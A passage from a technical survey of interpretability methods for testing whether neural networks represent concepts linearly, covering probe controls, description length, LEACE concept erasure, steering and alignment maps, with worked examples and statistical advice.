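A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 per cent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real tags is therefore poor evidence of anything non-linear in ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

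For an alignment map, the control would be an algorithm with arbitrary rules, and selectivity would be the difference in interchange-intervention accuracy between the algorithm being tested and the control. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had already tried control tasks with causal abstraction. In the four-input lookup-table example, some map fits each of the 4,096 ways to fill in the free answers, so selectivity would be zero. Sutter and colleagues' addition experiments also amount to a control, because their maps could make the carry change the answer by 3 or 7 as well as by 10.

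Low selectivity is a reason to be cautious about the class of maps, but it doesn't show that a particular match is false. A reversible network powerful enough to decode an onion representation might also fit random rules, which would make a correct match look suspicious.

Researchers also have to choose what to randomise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for probes that predict whether inserting a hidden state will help a model solve a task. The first gives the same random label to every state at a given position in the model's reasoning, which tests whether the probe has learned more than position. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Average selectivity against the shuffled labels was 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

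A sensible control can still mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A word's random tag is also easier to learn when the word's identity is easy to find in the activations.

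### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a number of bits. Imagine sending the labels to someone who has the activations but not the labels. A good probe makes the message shorter, but the sender has to describe the probe too. The total length is

L = KL(β‖α) − average over θ of Σ log₂ p_θ(y | h).

Here θ is the probe's weights, α is a distribution over weights that the sender and receiver agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. KL(β‖α) is the code length for the probe, and the remaining term is the code length for the labels once the receiver has the probe.

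In a second version, the sender transmits labels but not the probe. After the first block of labels is sent, both sides train the same probe on it, and the sender uses that probe to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no labels, and after the first 1,000 the probe gives the right label a probability of 0.99. Sending all the labels would take about 1,000 + 9,000 × 0.0145 = 1,130 bits, compared with 10,000 if the probe learned nothing.

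The table shows results from the first version for ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. Lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but describing them took more bits. The second version gave the same ordering at every layer.

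With an alignment map, the labels would be the algorithm's answers after each swap. Distributed alignment search already minimises the description length of those answers, so the change would be to add the description length of the map. In the four-input example, recording which of 4,096 tables the map contains takes 12 bits. Sending the 12 free answers directly takes the same number, so the match compresses nothing. The map for the one-dimensional onion needs only a sign function and a subtraction, however many swaps there are. Description length therefore distinguishes a lookup table from a real non-linear code, which restricting the map to be linear can't do.

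This measure doesn't exclude the other false matches. The circuit with the idle d₁ needs only one multiplication, and a parasite feature needs little more than a rotation, which genuine linear variables also need. The measure also depends on how researchers search for the map, because a search that stops too early can miss a short description.

### Accuracy against complexity

The choice of α is arbitrary too. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, point out that researchers can always pick it to favour certain probes. They prefer to report the whole trade-off. Their method plots each probe's accuracy against its complexity and keeps the probes that no other probe beats on both, which form a Pareto frontier. For linear probes with a weight matrix W, they minimise

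−Σ log p(y | h) + λ‖W‖*,

where ‖W‖* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along different axes). Raising λ gives simpler and usually less accurate probes.

Neither end of the frontier between probe accuracy and simplicity is informative alone. Under a weak assumption, a language model's activations contain as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, so the accuracy of probes of unlimited complexity shows nothing about the model. Judged by simplicity alone, a code that gives every word its own coordinate ranks above BERT's activations, which is absurd if the aim is to learn what BERT has computed.

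The Pythia results, in which maps with more layers matched earlier in training, already give a rough frontier for alignment maps. Researchers could compare it with the frontier for an untrained network and look for matches that need simpler maps after training. But the complexity measures used for probes don't carry over well to alignment maps. A rotation in d dimensions has d singular values equal to 1, so its nuclear norm is d whether or not it finds the right variable. Counting layers doesn't help with parasites, which appeared with maps barely more complex than rotations. A frontier makes the choice of complexity explicit, but researchers still have to decide which part of it counts as evidence.

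### What the next component could read

A limit taken from the network itself would be less arbitrary. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, argue that a probe should have the same form as the component that receives the activation. They measure

I_V(h → a) = H_V(a) − H_V(a | h),

where V is the set of functions that the component could compute with any choice of weights. H_V(a | h) is the lowest average value of −log₂ q(a | h) that any function q in V can reach, so it measures the uncertainty about a that remains after the best possible reading of h. H_V(a) is the uncertainty without h.

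To study grammar, they trained a probe built like an attention head to recover each sentence's syntax tree. English sentences contained an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their trees, and the probe extracted 28.0 of them from BERT. A more constrained probe, which used the same matrix for queries and keys, extracted only 23. BERT's attention heads could therefore have extracted this information, but none produced weights that strongly resembled a syntax tree, so whether they did remained an open question.

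The same limit on alignment maps would justify requiring linearity in some places. If the next component is a single neuron or a linear step, it can read only a weighted sum. If it is a whole feed-forward block, the limit would allow some non-linear variables but rule out a table covering every possible text, which would be too large. But parasite features would pass, because the next block can easily read both gender and verb number. The limit also covers only reading the variable, and false matches depend just as much on what the inverse map writes back.

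The choice of how many steps to allow remains arbitrary for onion representations, which a network reads one token at a time. A one-step limit would exclude the later tokens, even though the network uses them. Allowing all the remaining steps would include those tokens, but also nearly anything else a deep network can compute.

### Concepts with sparse effects

Another approach constrains the concepts' effects instead of the map's form. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues sort a model's outputs into groups and look for a short list of concepts z that explains the groups. They assume that the probability of group c is proportional to exp(w_cᵀz), and that for each concept there is a pair of groups where moving from one to the other requires changing only that concept.

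In their example, a model judges from a short biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. It tends to answer yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants the answer depends on gender. Going from male to female accountants changes only gender, so in (gender, occupation) coordinates the change is proportional to (1, 0). If we rotated the coordinates by 45 degrees, the same change would be proportional to (0.71, 0.71). Requiring that only one number change excludes such rotations. Goyal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method recovers the true concepts except for their order and scale.

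On artificial data with two concepts and linear mixing, the concepts recovered with the sparsity constraint had an average correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, compared with at most 0.76 for methods without it. With three concepts and the hardest non-linear mixing, the gap was smaller, with correlations of 0.89 with the constraint and 0.86 without it.

The method can read non-linear codes, and it wouldn't propose that gender controls verb number, because it starts from the model's behaviour. However, it doesn't intervene on the model, so an idle neuron that copied a useful concept could take that concept's place. The first assumption also excludes some true algorithms. In the hierarchical equality task, the answer depends on whether E₁ and E₂ agree, which no weighted sum of the two can determine. The constraint would therefore reject the correct variables even in the network that Geiger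 and colleagues built by hand to use them.

### Which changes of coordinates are safe

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start from a match in which each concept already has its own block of coordinates. They find that the only further changes of coordinates that preserve every possible match built on those blocks are maps that recode each block separately, in any invertible way, linear or not, and then reorder the coordinates.

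An example with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, shows why. We replace x₁ with y₁, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise, and keep y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means setting y₁ to whatever value y₂ has, rather than to a fixed value. The map for the circuit with the idle d₁ mixes the circuit's two values in the same way, so the theorem gives a precise reason to say that this map changes the circuit's causal structure.

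The guarantee concerns all matches on the given blocks, but a map that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular match. Suppose the first concept is whether x₁ and x₂ differ, and the second is whether x₃ and x₄ differ. Flipping both x₁ and x₂ whenever x₃ is 1 mixes the blocks but preserves both concepts, so mixing blocks does not by itself make a map false.

The larger difficulty is that someone has to choose the blocks. The rule excludes the rotation that worked on the trained equality network if each neuron is a block, but it excludes nothing if the whole layer is one block. Safe changes of coordinates also preserve false matches just as they preserve true ones. The theorem is more useful for transferring a match from one network to another, which Zaghw and colleagues did with some success in a small artificial experiment.

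### Staying near natural activations

Penalties for unnatural activations constrain the result of a swap. *MANCE* (2026) states the idea behind them as a hypothesis. Among edits with the same effect on a target concept, those that stay within the region of natural activations should do less damage to other concepts. With the penalty from *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, the loss for an alignment map becomes

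L = L_DAS + ε[½‖h′ − h*‖² − ½cos(h′, h*)].

Here h′ is the edited activation, and h* is the average of natural activations that already have the variable values the swap should produce. In an artificial task with ten classes, maps trained on a version of the bracketed term alone had an interchange-intervention accuracy of 0.9988, compared with 0.997 for maps trained on the usual loss. The first group also transferred better to classes left out of training. Across runs, a measure of how far edited activations were from natural ones explained 73 per cent of the variation in transfer accuracy.

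This penalty can catch a parasite feature that a simple check for unnatural activations would miss. In the example with gender g and verb number n, the false swap produced (1, 1), the natural activation for "women". But if all the subjects in the experiment are singular, the average for feminine subjects is (1, −1). The edited activation is a distance of 2 from that average, so the penalty counts against the match. The carry is a harder case. If h* averages over sums with the same tens digits and no carry, those sums already have the lower answer, so moving towards h* would lower the answer whether or not the model has a carry variable.

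The penalty allows onion representations, because a correct swap produces the activation of another real sequence, but it also allows lookup tables. The table in the four-input example can send each new combination to any activation that gives the right answer. Base 1 with source 3 should have E₁ False and E₂ True, like input 3, so the map can return a point right next to input 3's activation. A lookup table with every entry chosen this way can bring the penalty arbitrarily close to its minimum.

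The description-length constraint would rule out that table, and the penalty would rule out the gender parasite, so the two constraints are more useful together than separately. The circuit with the idle d₁ passes both, since its map is short and its edited activations are natural. Deleting d₁ wouldn't change the circuit's answers, which would show that d₁ is idle, though removal tests are less conclusive in large networks.

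## How can linearity be tested layer by layer?

No single test can show both that a layer represents a concept linearly and that the network uses that representation. Running several tests on the same layer can give stronger evidence, because the tests fail in different ways. It makes sense to start with probes, which need little compute, then erase the linear information, and only then try steering vectors and alignment maps.

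### Fixing the claim

Researchers should first specify the items that Lee and colleagues list: the model, location, feature, dataset and tolerance. In a language model, the location includes both a layer and a token position. For example, in "The film was not bad. This review is", the sentiment might become readable at "bad" in one layer and at "is" several layers later.

Researchers need to choose which version of the linearity claim to test, such as a fixed displacement, a linear readout or use by the network, because evidence for one may not support another.

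Yao and colleagues describe a study in which Arditi and colleagues computed a mean-difference vector for refusing requests and used two versions of it. They added the full-length vector to activations, and they also rescaled it to length 1 to remove the activations' component along it. Both edits worked, but only the first depends on the vector's length, so the two results support different claims.

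Researchers should also describe how they prepared the activations. Multiplying one coordinate by 10 makes no difference to an ordinary linear probe, which can divide that coordinate's weight by 10. But if training penalises large weights, as it often does, the probe relies more on the enlarged coordinate because a smaller weight now has the same effect.

### Linear against non-linear probes

The first test is to train a linear probe and a small non-linear probe on the same examples, tune them with equal effort, and score both on new texts. If only the non-linear probe meets the tolerance, the claim of a linear readout fails for that layer and dataset.

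Comparing linear and non-linear probes can mislead in both directions. A non-linear probe may do better because it computes the concept from simpler ones, as it can compute disc colour in Othello from ownership and turn. With too few examples, it may do no better than a linear probe even though the representation is non-linear. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labels for 1,000 texts perfectly, so only its score on new texts counts.

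AUROC is a safer score than accuracy when one label is much more common than the other. If 90 per cent of texts lack the concept, a probe that always predicts "no" is 90 per cent accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5.

### One non-linear feature among eight

A 2026 puzzle in technical AI safety provides a real case. It used a small classifier that turns a text into 384 numbers and passes them through a five-layer network, which reports whether the text has each of eight features. The classifier was more than 95 per cent accurate on all eight. The puzzle asked which feature was not linear in the 64 activations after the second layer. One solver trained both kinds of probe and got these AUROCs:

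| Feature | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Question | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Colour | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Food | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Sentiment | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Country | 0.487 | 0.987 |
| Person | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Body part | 0.999 | 0.998 |

A gap of 0.5 identifies the feature but doesn't show how it is encoded. The solver first checked whether "country" was a simple combination of two other features, such as "food or person", but none of the 63 combinations tested matched it more than 51.2 per cent of the time. The length of the activation gave an AUROC of 0.79, which suggested that distance from some centre mattered. A probe using squares and products of the eight strongest principal components reached an AUROC of 0.973, and almost all of its performance came from one direction.

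That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the linear probe for food, so the classifier had encoded both features along nearly the same line. Texts about food were on one side of zero and other texts on the other, and texts that mentioned a country were closer to zero than those that didn't. The square of the food probe's score therefore predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976.

Suppose the positions are −3 for neither feature, −1 for country only, +1 for both and +3 for food only. Mentioning a country then adds 2 to a text without food and subtracts 2 from a text with food. So "country" has neither a linear readout nor a fixed displacement at this layer, unlike the onion representations, which have fixed displacements. A later layer can make "country" linear by computing ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x is the position, because this sum is 3 without a country and 1 with one. Some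 later layer must make it linear, since the classifier's final step is a weighted sum for each feature.

Testing only the second layer would therefore give the wrong impression of the whole network. The puzzle doesn't show how often such codes arise, because the puzzle-setters chose a network that contained one. The solver's scores also all come from probes, so they don't show that the later layers read "country" from this line.

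### Erasing everything a linear probe can use

The next test removes the linear information and checks what is left. The usual method is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. For a yes-or-no concept, it changes each activation h to

r(h) = h − (wᵀ(h − μ))v, with w = Σ⁻¹v / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

Here v is the mean difference, μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance of the activations. LEACE measures the concept with the probe w and subtracts v in proportion.

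If the two overlapping features, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), vary independently around zero, LEACE erases feature 1 by measuring its strength with the probe (1, −0.75) and subtracting that much of the direction (1, 0). An activation of (2.6, 0.8), in which feature 1 has strength 2, becomes (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly feature 2. Removing everything along (1, 0) would also erase feature 1, but it would subtract 2.6 instead of 2. According to *MidSteer* (2026), the two edits are the same if the activations have an average of zero and vary equally and independently in every coordinate.

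*LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method, proves that linear probes do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. If the averages are equal, any linear score has the same average in every class. Standard training losses are convex, so replacing each class's scores with their average never increases the loss. Therefore, no linear probe can beat one that gives every text the same score.

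This guarantee concerns the loss, so after erasure a threshold on a linear score can still classify texts well, though not perfectly. Suppose the score is 0 for every text without the concept. For texts with the concept, it is 1 in nine cases out of ten and −9 in the tenth. Both averages are zero, so a probe trained on the score with the usual logistic loss learns nothing. Yet a threshold of 0.5 classifies 95 per cent of a balanced dataset correctly.

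The averages are also equal only on the data used to fit the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a fully trained linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on those data by construction, so the score isn't evidence that erasure will work on other data. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) avoids this problem by using separate examples to fit the eraser, train a new probe and test that probe. The probe has to be new because an edit that only shrinks a direction a hundredfold would make the old probe fail, but a new one could compensate by multiplying its weight by 100.

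Linear information can even survive in plain sight if the concept is correlated with something else. Suppose 80 per cent of true statements are about cities and 80 per cent of false ones are sums. After erasure, a coordinate might have these values:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2 | 5 |
| Sums | −3 | 0 |

True and false statements both average 1, but a threshold separates them perfectly among cities alone or sums alone. He and colleagues found the same pattern in chest X-rays, where chest tubes are strongly associated with collapsed lungs. After LEACE, linear probes could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Researchers should therefore also test the probe within each group, and can fit an eraser that equalises the averages there.

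### What a non-linear probe finds afterwards

If a non-linear probe also falls to chance after LEACE, there is no sign of a second, non-linear code. If it still succeeds, the layer contains information about the concept beyond the difference in averages, which refutes the claim that the concept is encoded only linearly. The concept may still be linearly readable, since this result can occur even when the original linear probe was excellent.

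*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used LEACE to erase linearly decodable information about an image's background at layer 9 of the vision model DINOv2 while the model continued to train. At that layer, a newly fitted linear probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.59, but a non-linear probe stayed above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers.

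The two kinds of background had equal averages but varied in different directions. In a simple version, one class has the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average to zero, but ReLU(h₁ + h₂) + ReLU(−h₁ − h₂) is 2 for the first and 0 for the second. The next layer can therefore make the class linearly readable again. The puzzle solver produced a similar encoding by training a classifier against a linear probe for "country". After training, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.519 and a non-linear probe had one of 0.974. If a model was trained against linear probes, a linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the concept is missing.

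Erased information can also return without further training. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), erasing a measure of an object's spatial extent after the first block reduced a linear probe's R² from 0.903 to about zero on new data. After the next attention step, R² was 0.909, compared with 0.912 without erasure. If erasing a concept at one layer doesn't affect the output, the next layer may have rebuilt it.

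This makes an experiment in *LEACE* harder to interpret. The experiment erased parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. BERT's predictions changed little when the erased layer was among the first eight, and changed most at layer 11, although other work had found that probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. The paper concludes that the effect is concentrated in layer 11. But erasing from an early layer also leaves more later layers that could rebuild the information.

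Erasing the concept at every layer prevents this. The erasers have to be fitted in order, from the first layer to the last, because each one changes the activations that the next receives. In the paper, erasing parts of speech this way raised LLaMA 7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. The loss of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 0.62 to 3.20. That is worse than the 2.66 from guessing words by their frequency alone, so the erasure probably damaged more than the model's use of parts of speech.

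Random subspaces are a weak control here. Seventeen random directions in a 4,096-dimensional activation space account on average for only 0.4 per cent of the variation, while the directions for a prominent concept may account for far more. Erasing another concept that accounts for a similar share of the variation would be a fairer comparison.

If a non-linear code remains, researchers can try to erase it too. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects activations onto fewer dimensions. Removing more dimensions makes the concept harder to recover, but it also removes other information, so a change in the model's output is harder to attribute to the concept.

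### New templates and tasks

A probe that passes these tests on one dataset may still have learned a shortcut, so researchers should also test it on templates and tasks left out of its training and compare its results with those of a classifier given only the text.

When a probe fails on a task omitted from its training, two more probes can narrow down the possible explanations. If a probe trained on the omitted task also fails, the model may not represent the concept linearly for that task. If it succeeds, a probe trained on all the tasks together shows whether a single direction can work for all of them.

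### Adding a direction at several strengths

Steering can test the two properties in Olah's definition of linearity, addition and scaling. Researchers add av to the activation, where v is the concept's direction and a takes several values, including negative ones. They record how the model's answer and the score of a probe at a later layer change. They also add a random vector of the same length to estimate how much of the effect comes from the vector's size rather than its direction.

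The effect on the answer should be measured in log-odds. If each unit of v adds 2 to the log-odds of "yes", the probability goes from 0.50 to 0.88 and then to 0.98. The second step looks much smaller than the first in probability, although both add the same amount to the log-odds.

Even log-odds stop rising in proportion when the push is large, because each block rescales the activation before using it. Suppose the activation has length 10, and v has length 1 and is at right angles to it. After adding a times v and rescaling the result to length 1, the part along v is a/√(100 + a²). Doubling a from 1 to 2 nearly doubles this part, from 0.10 to 0.20, but doubling a from 10 to 20 raises it only from 0.71 to 0.89. So a curve that flattens at high strengths is not evidence against a linear representation. The test is informative at strengths within the range that real inputs produce along v.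 If the effect reverses within that range, or depends heavily on the starting text, a single fixed displacement describes the concept poorly.

For additivity, researchers steer with two concepts separately and together. If f is the log-odds of an answer, the interaction is

f(h + v₁ + v₂) − f(h + v₁) − f(h + v₂) + f(h).

The interaction between two changes is zero if their effects add up. But a large interaction doesn't show that the representation is non-linear. In the hierarchical equality task, the answer is True when the variables E₁ and E₂ agree. Suppose f is 4 for True and −4 for False. If both variables start out True, changing either one gives −4 and changing both gives 4, so the interaction is 4 − (−4) − (−4) + 4 = 16. Each variable could still have its own linear direction. The measured interaction should therefore be compared with the one the algorithm predicts, not with zero.

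Passing the test doesn't identify which concept a direction represents either. In the example of a parasite feature, pushing along the joint direction for gender and verb number changes the verb smoothly and in proportion, but only the verb-number component causes the change. An intervention landscape can reveal this by extending the test to two dimensions and showing where the real inputs lie.

### Alignment maps at every layer

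The last test is to train several classes of alignment map at each layer, using the same swaps for all of them. The swaps should change the algorithm's answer half the time, as they did in Sutter and colleagues' experiments on the task with three pairs of items. If only one swap in ten changed the answer, a map that did nothing would score 90 per cent.

High scores with linear maps are evidence that the network encodes the variable linearly, provided the checks for parasites pass. If linear maps fail and non-linear ones succeed, the network may encode the variable non-linearly, or the map may be computing the variable itself. If both fail, the search for a map may have gone wrong. For example, Sutter and colleagues could train maps for the two smallest Pythia models only after they used more precise arithmetic and a higher learning rate.

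The scores for a network not trained to use a particular algorithm show how hard the middle case is to interpret. On the task with three pairs, simple maps for the And-Or-And algorithm improved and then got worse in the last two layers as the network trained. Complex maps stayed close to perfect. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the network first learned a simple code for the variables and later replaced it with a non-linear one. The network could also have stopped storing the variables separately once it could compute the answer directly, and the complex maps could have rebuilt them.

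### Controls

Most of the ways in which these tests mislead have a control that can expose them, but none of the controls is conclusive.

| Control | What it can expose | Why passing it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | A probe or map that can fit any labels | The real labels may be easier to fit because of a shortcut |
| Randomly initialised copy | Success that doesn't depend on training | A trained network can make a false match easier to find |
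| Training checkpoints | A high score before the model learns the task | Two things can improve together without being connected |
| Random subspaces | Damage that any edit of that size would cause | Random directions contain little of the variation |
| Unseen entities | A separate rule memorised for each name | Parasite features also work on new inputs |
| Intervention landscape | Inputs that differ in one direction while outputs change in another | It shows only the plane that the map found |
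| Ablation | A subspace that the network can do without | A loss of accuracy may come from other information in the subspace |

Failing a control isn't always conclusive either. A powerful map can fit shuffled labels and still match the real ones. A network can also keep working after ablation because it has another copy of the concept. Sutter and colleagues didn't rely on ablation alone when they tested the carry.

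### Seeds and many layers

Researchers should report which part of the experiment each seed changed. Training ten probes on one model shows how stable the probe is, but researchers need to train several models to test whether another training run would produce the same representation. If probes on five separately trained models have an average AUROC of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average is about 0.86 to 0.94.

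It's more useful to show every run than only an average, which can hide exceptions such as the two of the five Pythia versions that behaved unlike the rest.

For their small networks, Sutter and colleagues plotted the best of ten runs together with the average and its confidence interval. The best run helps show whether a map exists, since a failed search is only weak evidence that there is none. But the best of ten noisy scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean, so comparing one method's best run with another's average would be unfair.

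Sentences about the same person or place in a test set aren't independent. If a test set has 1,000 sentences about 50 cities, researchers should resample whole cities when they calculate the confidence interval.

Testing many layers also raises the chance of a false positive. If a concept is absent from all 32 layers of a model, independent tests of each layer at a threshold of 0.05 have an 81 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of layers, giving 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. A permutation test then needs at least 639 shuffles of the labels to reach significance, because the smallest possible p-value from B shuffles is 1/(B + 1).

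Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so this correction is stricter than necessary. A better method is to shuffle the labels, train a probe at each layer on the same shuffled labels, and record the highest score. After 1,000 repetitions, a layer's score with the real labels counts as significant if it exceeds 95 per cent of those highest scores. Researchers who only want to report the best layer can choose it on one set of texts and measure its score on another.

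The puzzle shows why the best of many results needs this treatment. The solver's count of labels covered 1,500 texts. With that many texts, the best of 63 independent comparisons with a random feature would match about 53 per cent of the time, so the observed 51.2 per cent is no evidence of a connection.

### Statistical tests of linearity

Lee and colleagues discuss two attempts to test the linear representation hypothesis itself in this way. Reizinger and colleagues (2025) used images that people had labelled for properties such as an object's size or position. They tested whether linear decoders could predict these labels significantly better than chance from the second-to-last layer of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that embeddings aligned more linearly with attributes such as gender, age and occupation, and combined them more additively,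 than when the two were paired at random.

Lee and colleagues object that such tests need an assumption about what embeddings would look like without linear representations. Rejecting that alternative doesn't establish the hypothesis. The tests also rely on models of how the data arose, and these models may not hold for other datasets.

Beating chance is also a very low standard for linearity. In the one-dimensional onion representation, a threshold of 1 identifies the second token correctly in three of the four sequences. That 75 per cent accuracy would be ten standard errors above chance on 400 test sequences, even though the second token has no linear readout. A baseline of random pairings has the same limitation. Random pairing destroys every connection between the attribute and the embedding, so beating this baseline shows only that some of the connection is linear. Guo and colleagues'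 result on addition is more informative because it tests how attributes combine.

A more useful test would be to check whether a linear probe performs nearly as well as a non-linear one. Researchers could decide beforehand to accept the linear probe if the non-linear probe's AUROC is at most 0.02 higher. If the 95 per cent interval for the difference (non-linear minus linear) runs from −0.004 to 0.014, they can accept the linear probe as sufficient. If it runs from −0.03 to 0.04, they need more data. The conclusion still depends on the quality of the non-linear probe, because a better one might find a non-linear code that this one missed.

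### Three layers with different results

The following table gives invented numbers for a 28-layer language model that reads phrases such as "not bad" and then classifies a review as positive or negative. All activations come from the last token of the phrase. The probe scores are AUROCs, and "accuracy lost" is the drop in the model's accuracy after LEACE, in percentage points. Removing a random subspace lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. IIA is interchange-intervention accuracy, which would be 0.50 without any intervention.

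| Layer | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Non-linear probe after LEACE | Accuracy lost | IIA, linear map | IIA, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 14 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 31 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At layer 5, sentiment can be read only non-linearly. Erasing it with LEACE did no harm, but LEACE had little to remove because the class averages were already almost equal, so the model may still use sentiment at this layer. It may have a non-linear code for sentiment, or it may have stored "not" and "bad" separately without combining them yet. Linear probes for negation and for the adjective would help distinguish these possibilities, but the IIA of 0.94 doesn't, because the map itself could be combining the two words.

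The evidence that the model uses a linear representation is strongest at layer 14. The linear probe does as well as the non-linear one, and little sentiment information remains after erasure. Erasure also reduces the model's accuracy far more than removing a random subspace does, which makes a parasite feature less likely, since the model doesn't need one. The main doubt is whether LEACE also removed something correlated with sentiment, such as the topic of the review. Repeating the tests within each topic would address that.

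At layer 24, sentiment is linearly readable at the last token of the phrase, but later layers apparently don't use it there. Attention heads may already have copied it to the token where the model answers. Editing the phrase's last token would then have no effect on the answer, which would explain why even a non-linear map scores 0.50. This result applies only to that token, and the same layer could give results like those at layer 14 if tested at the token where the model answers.
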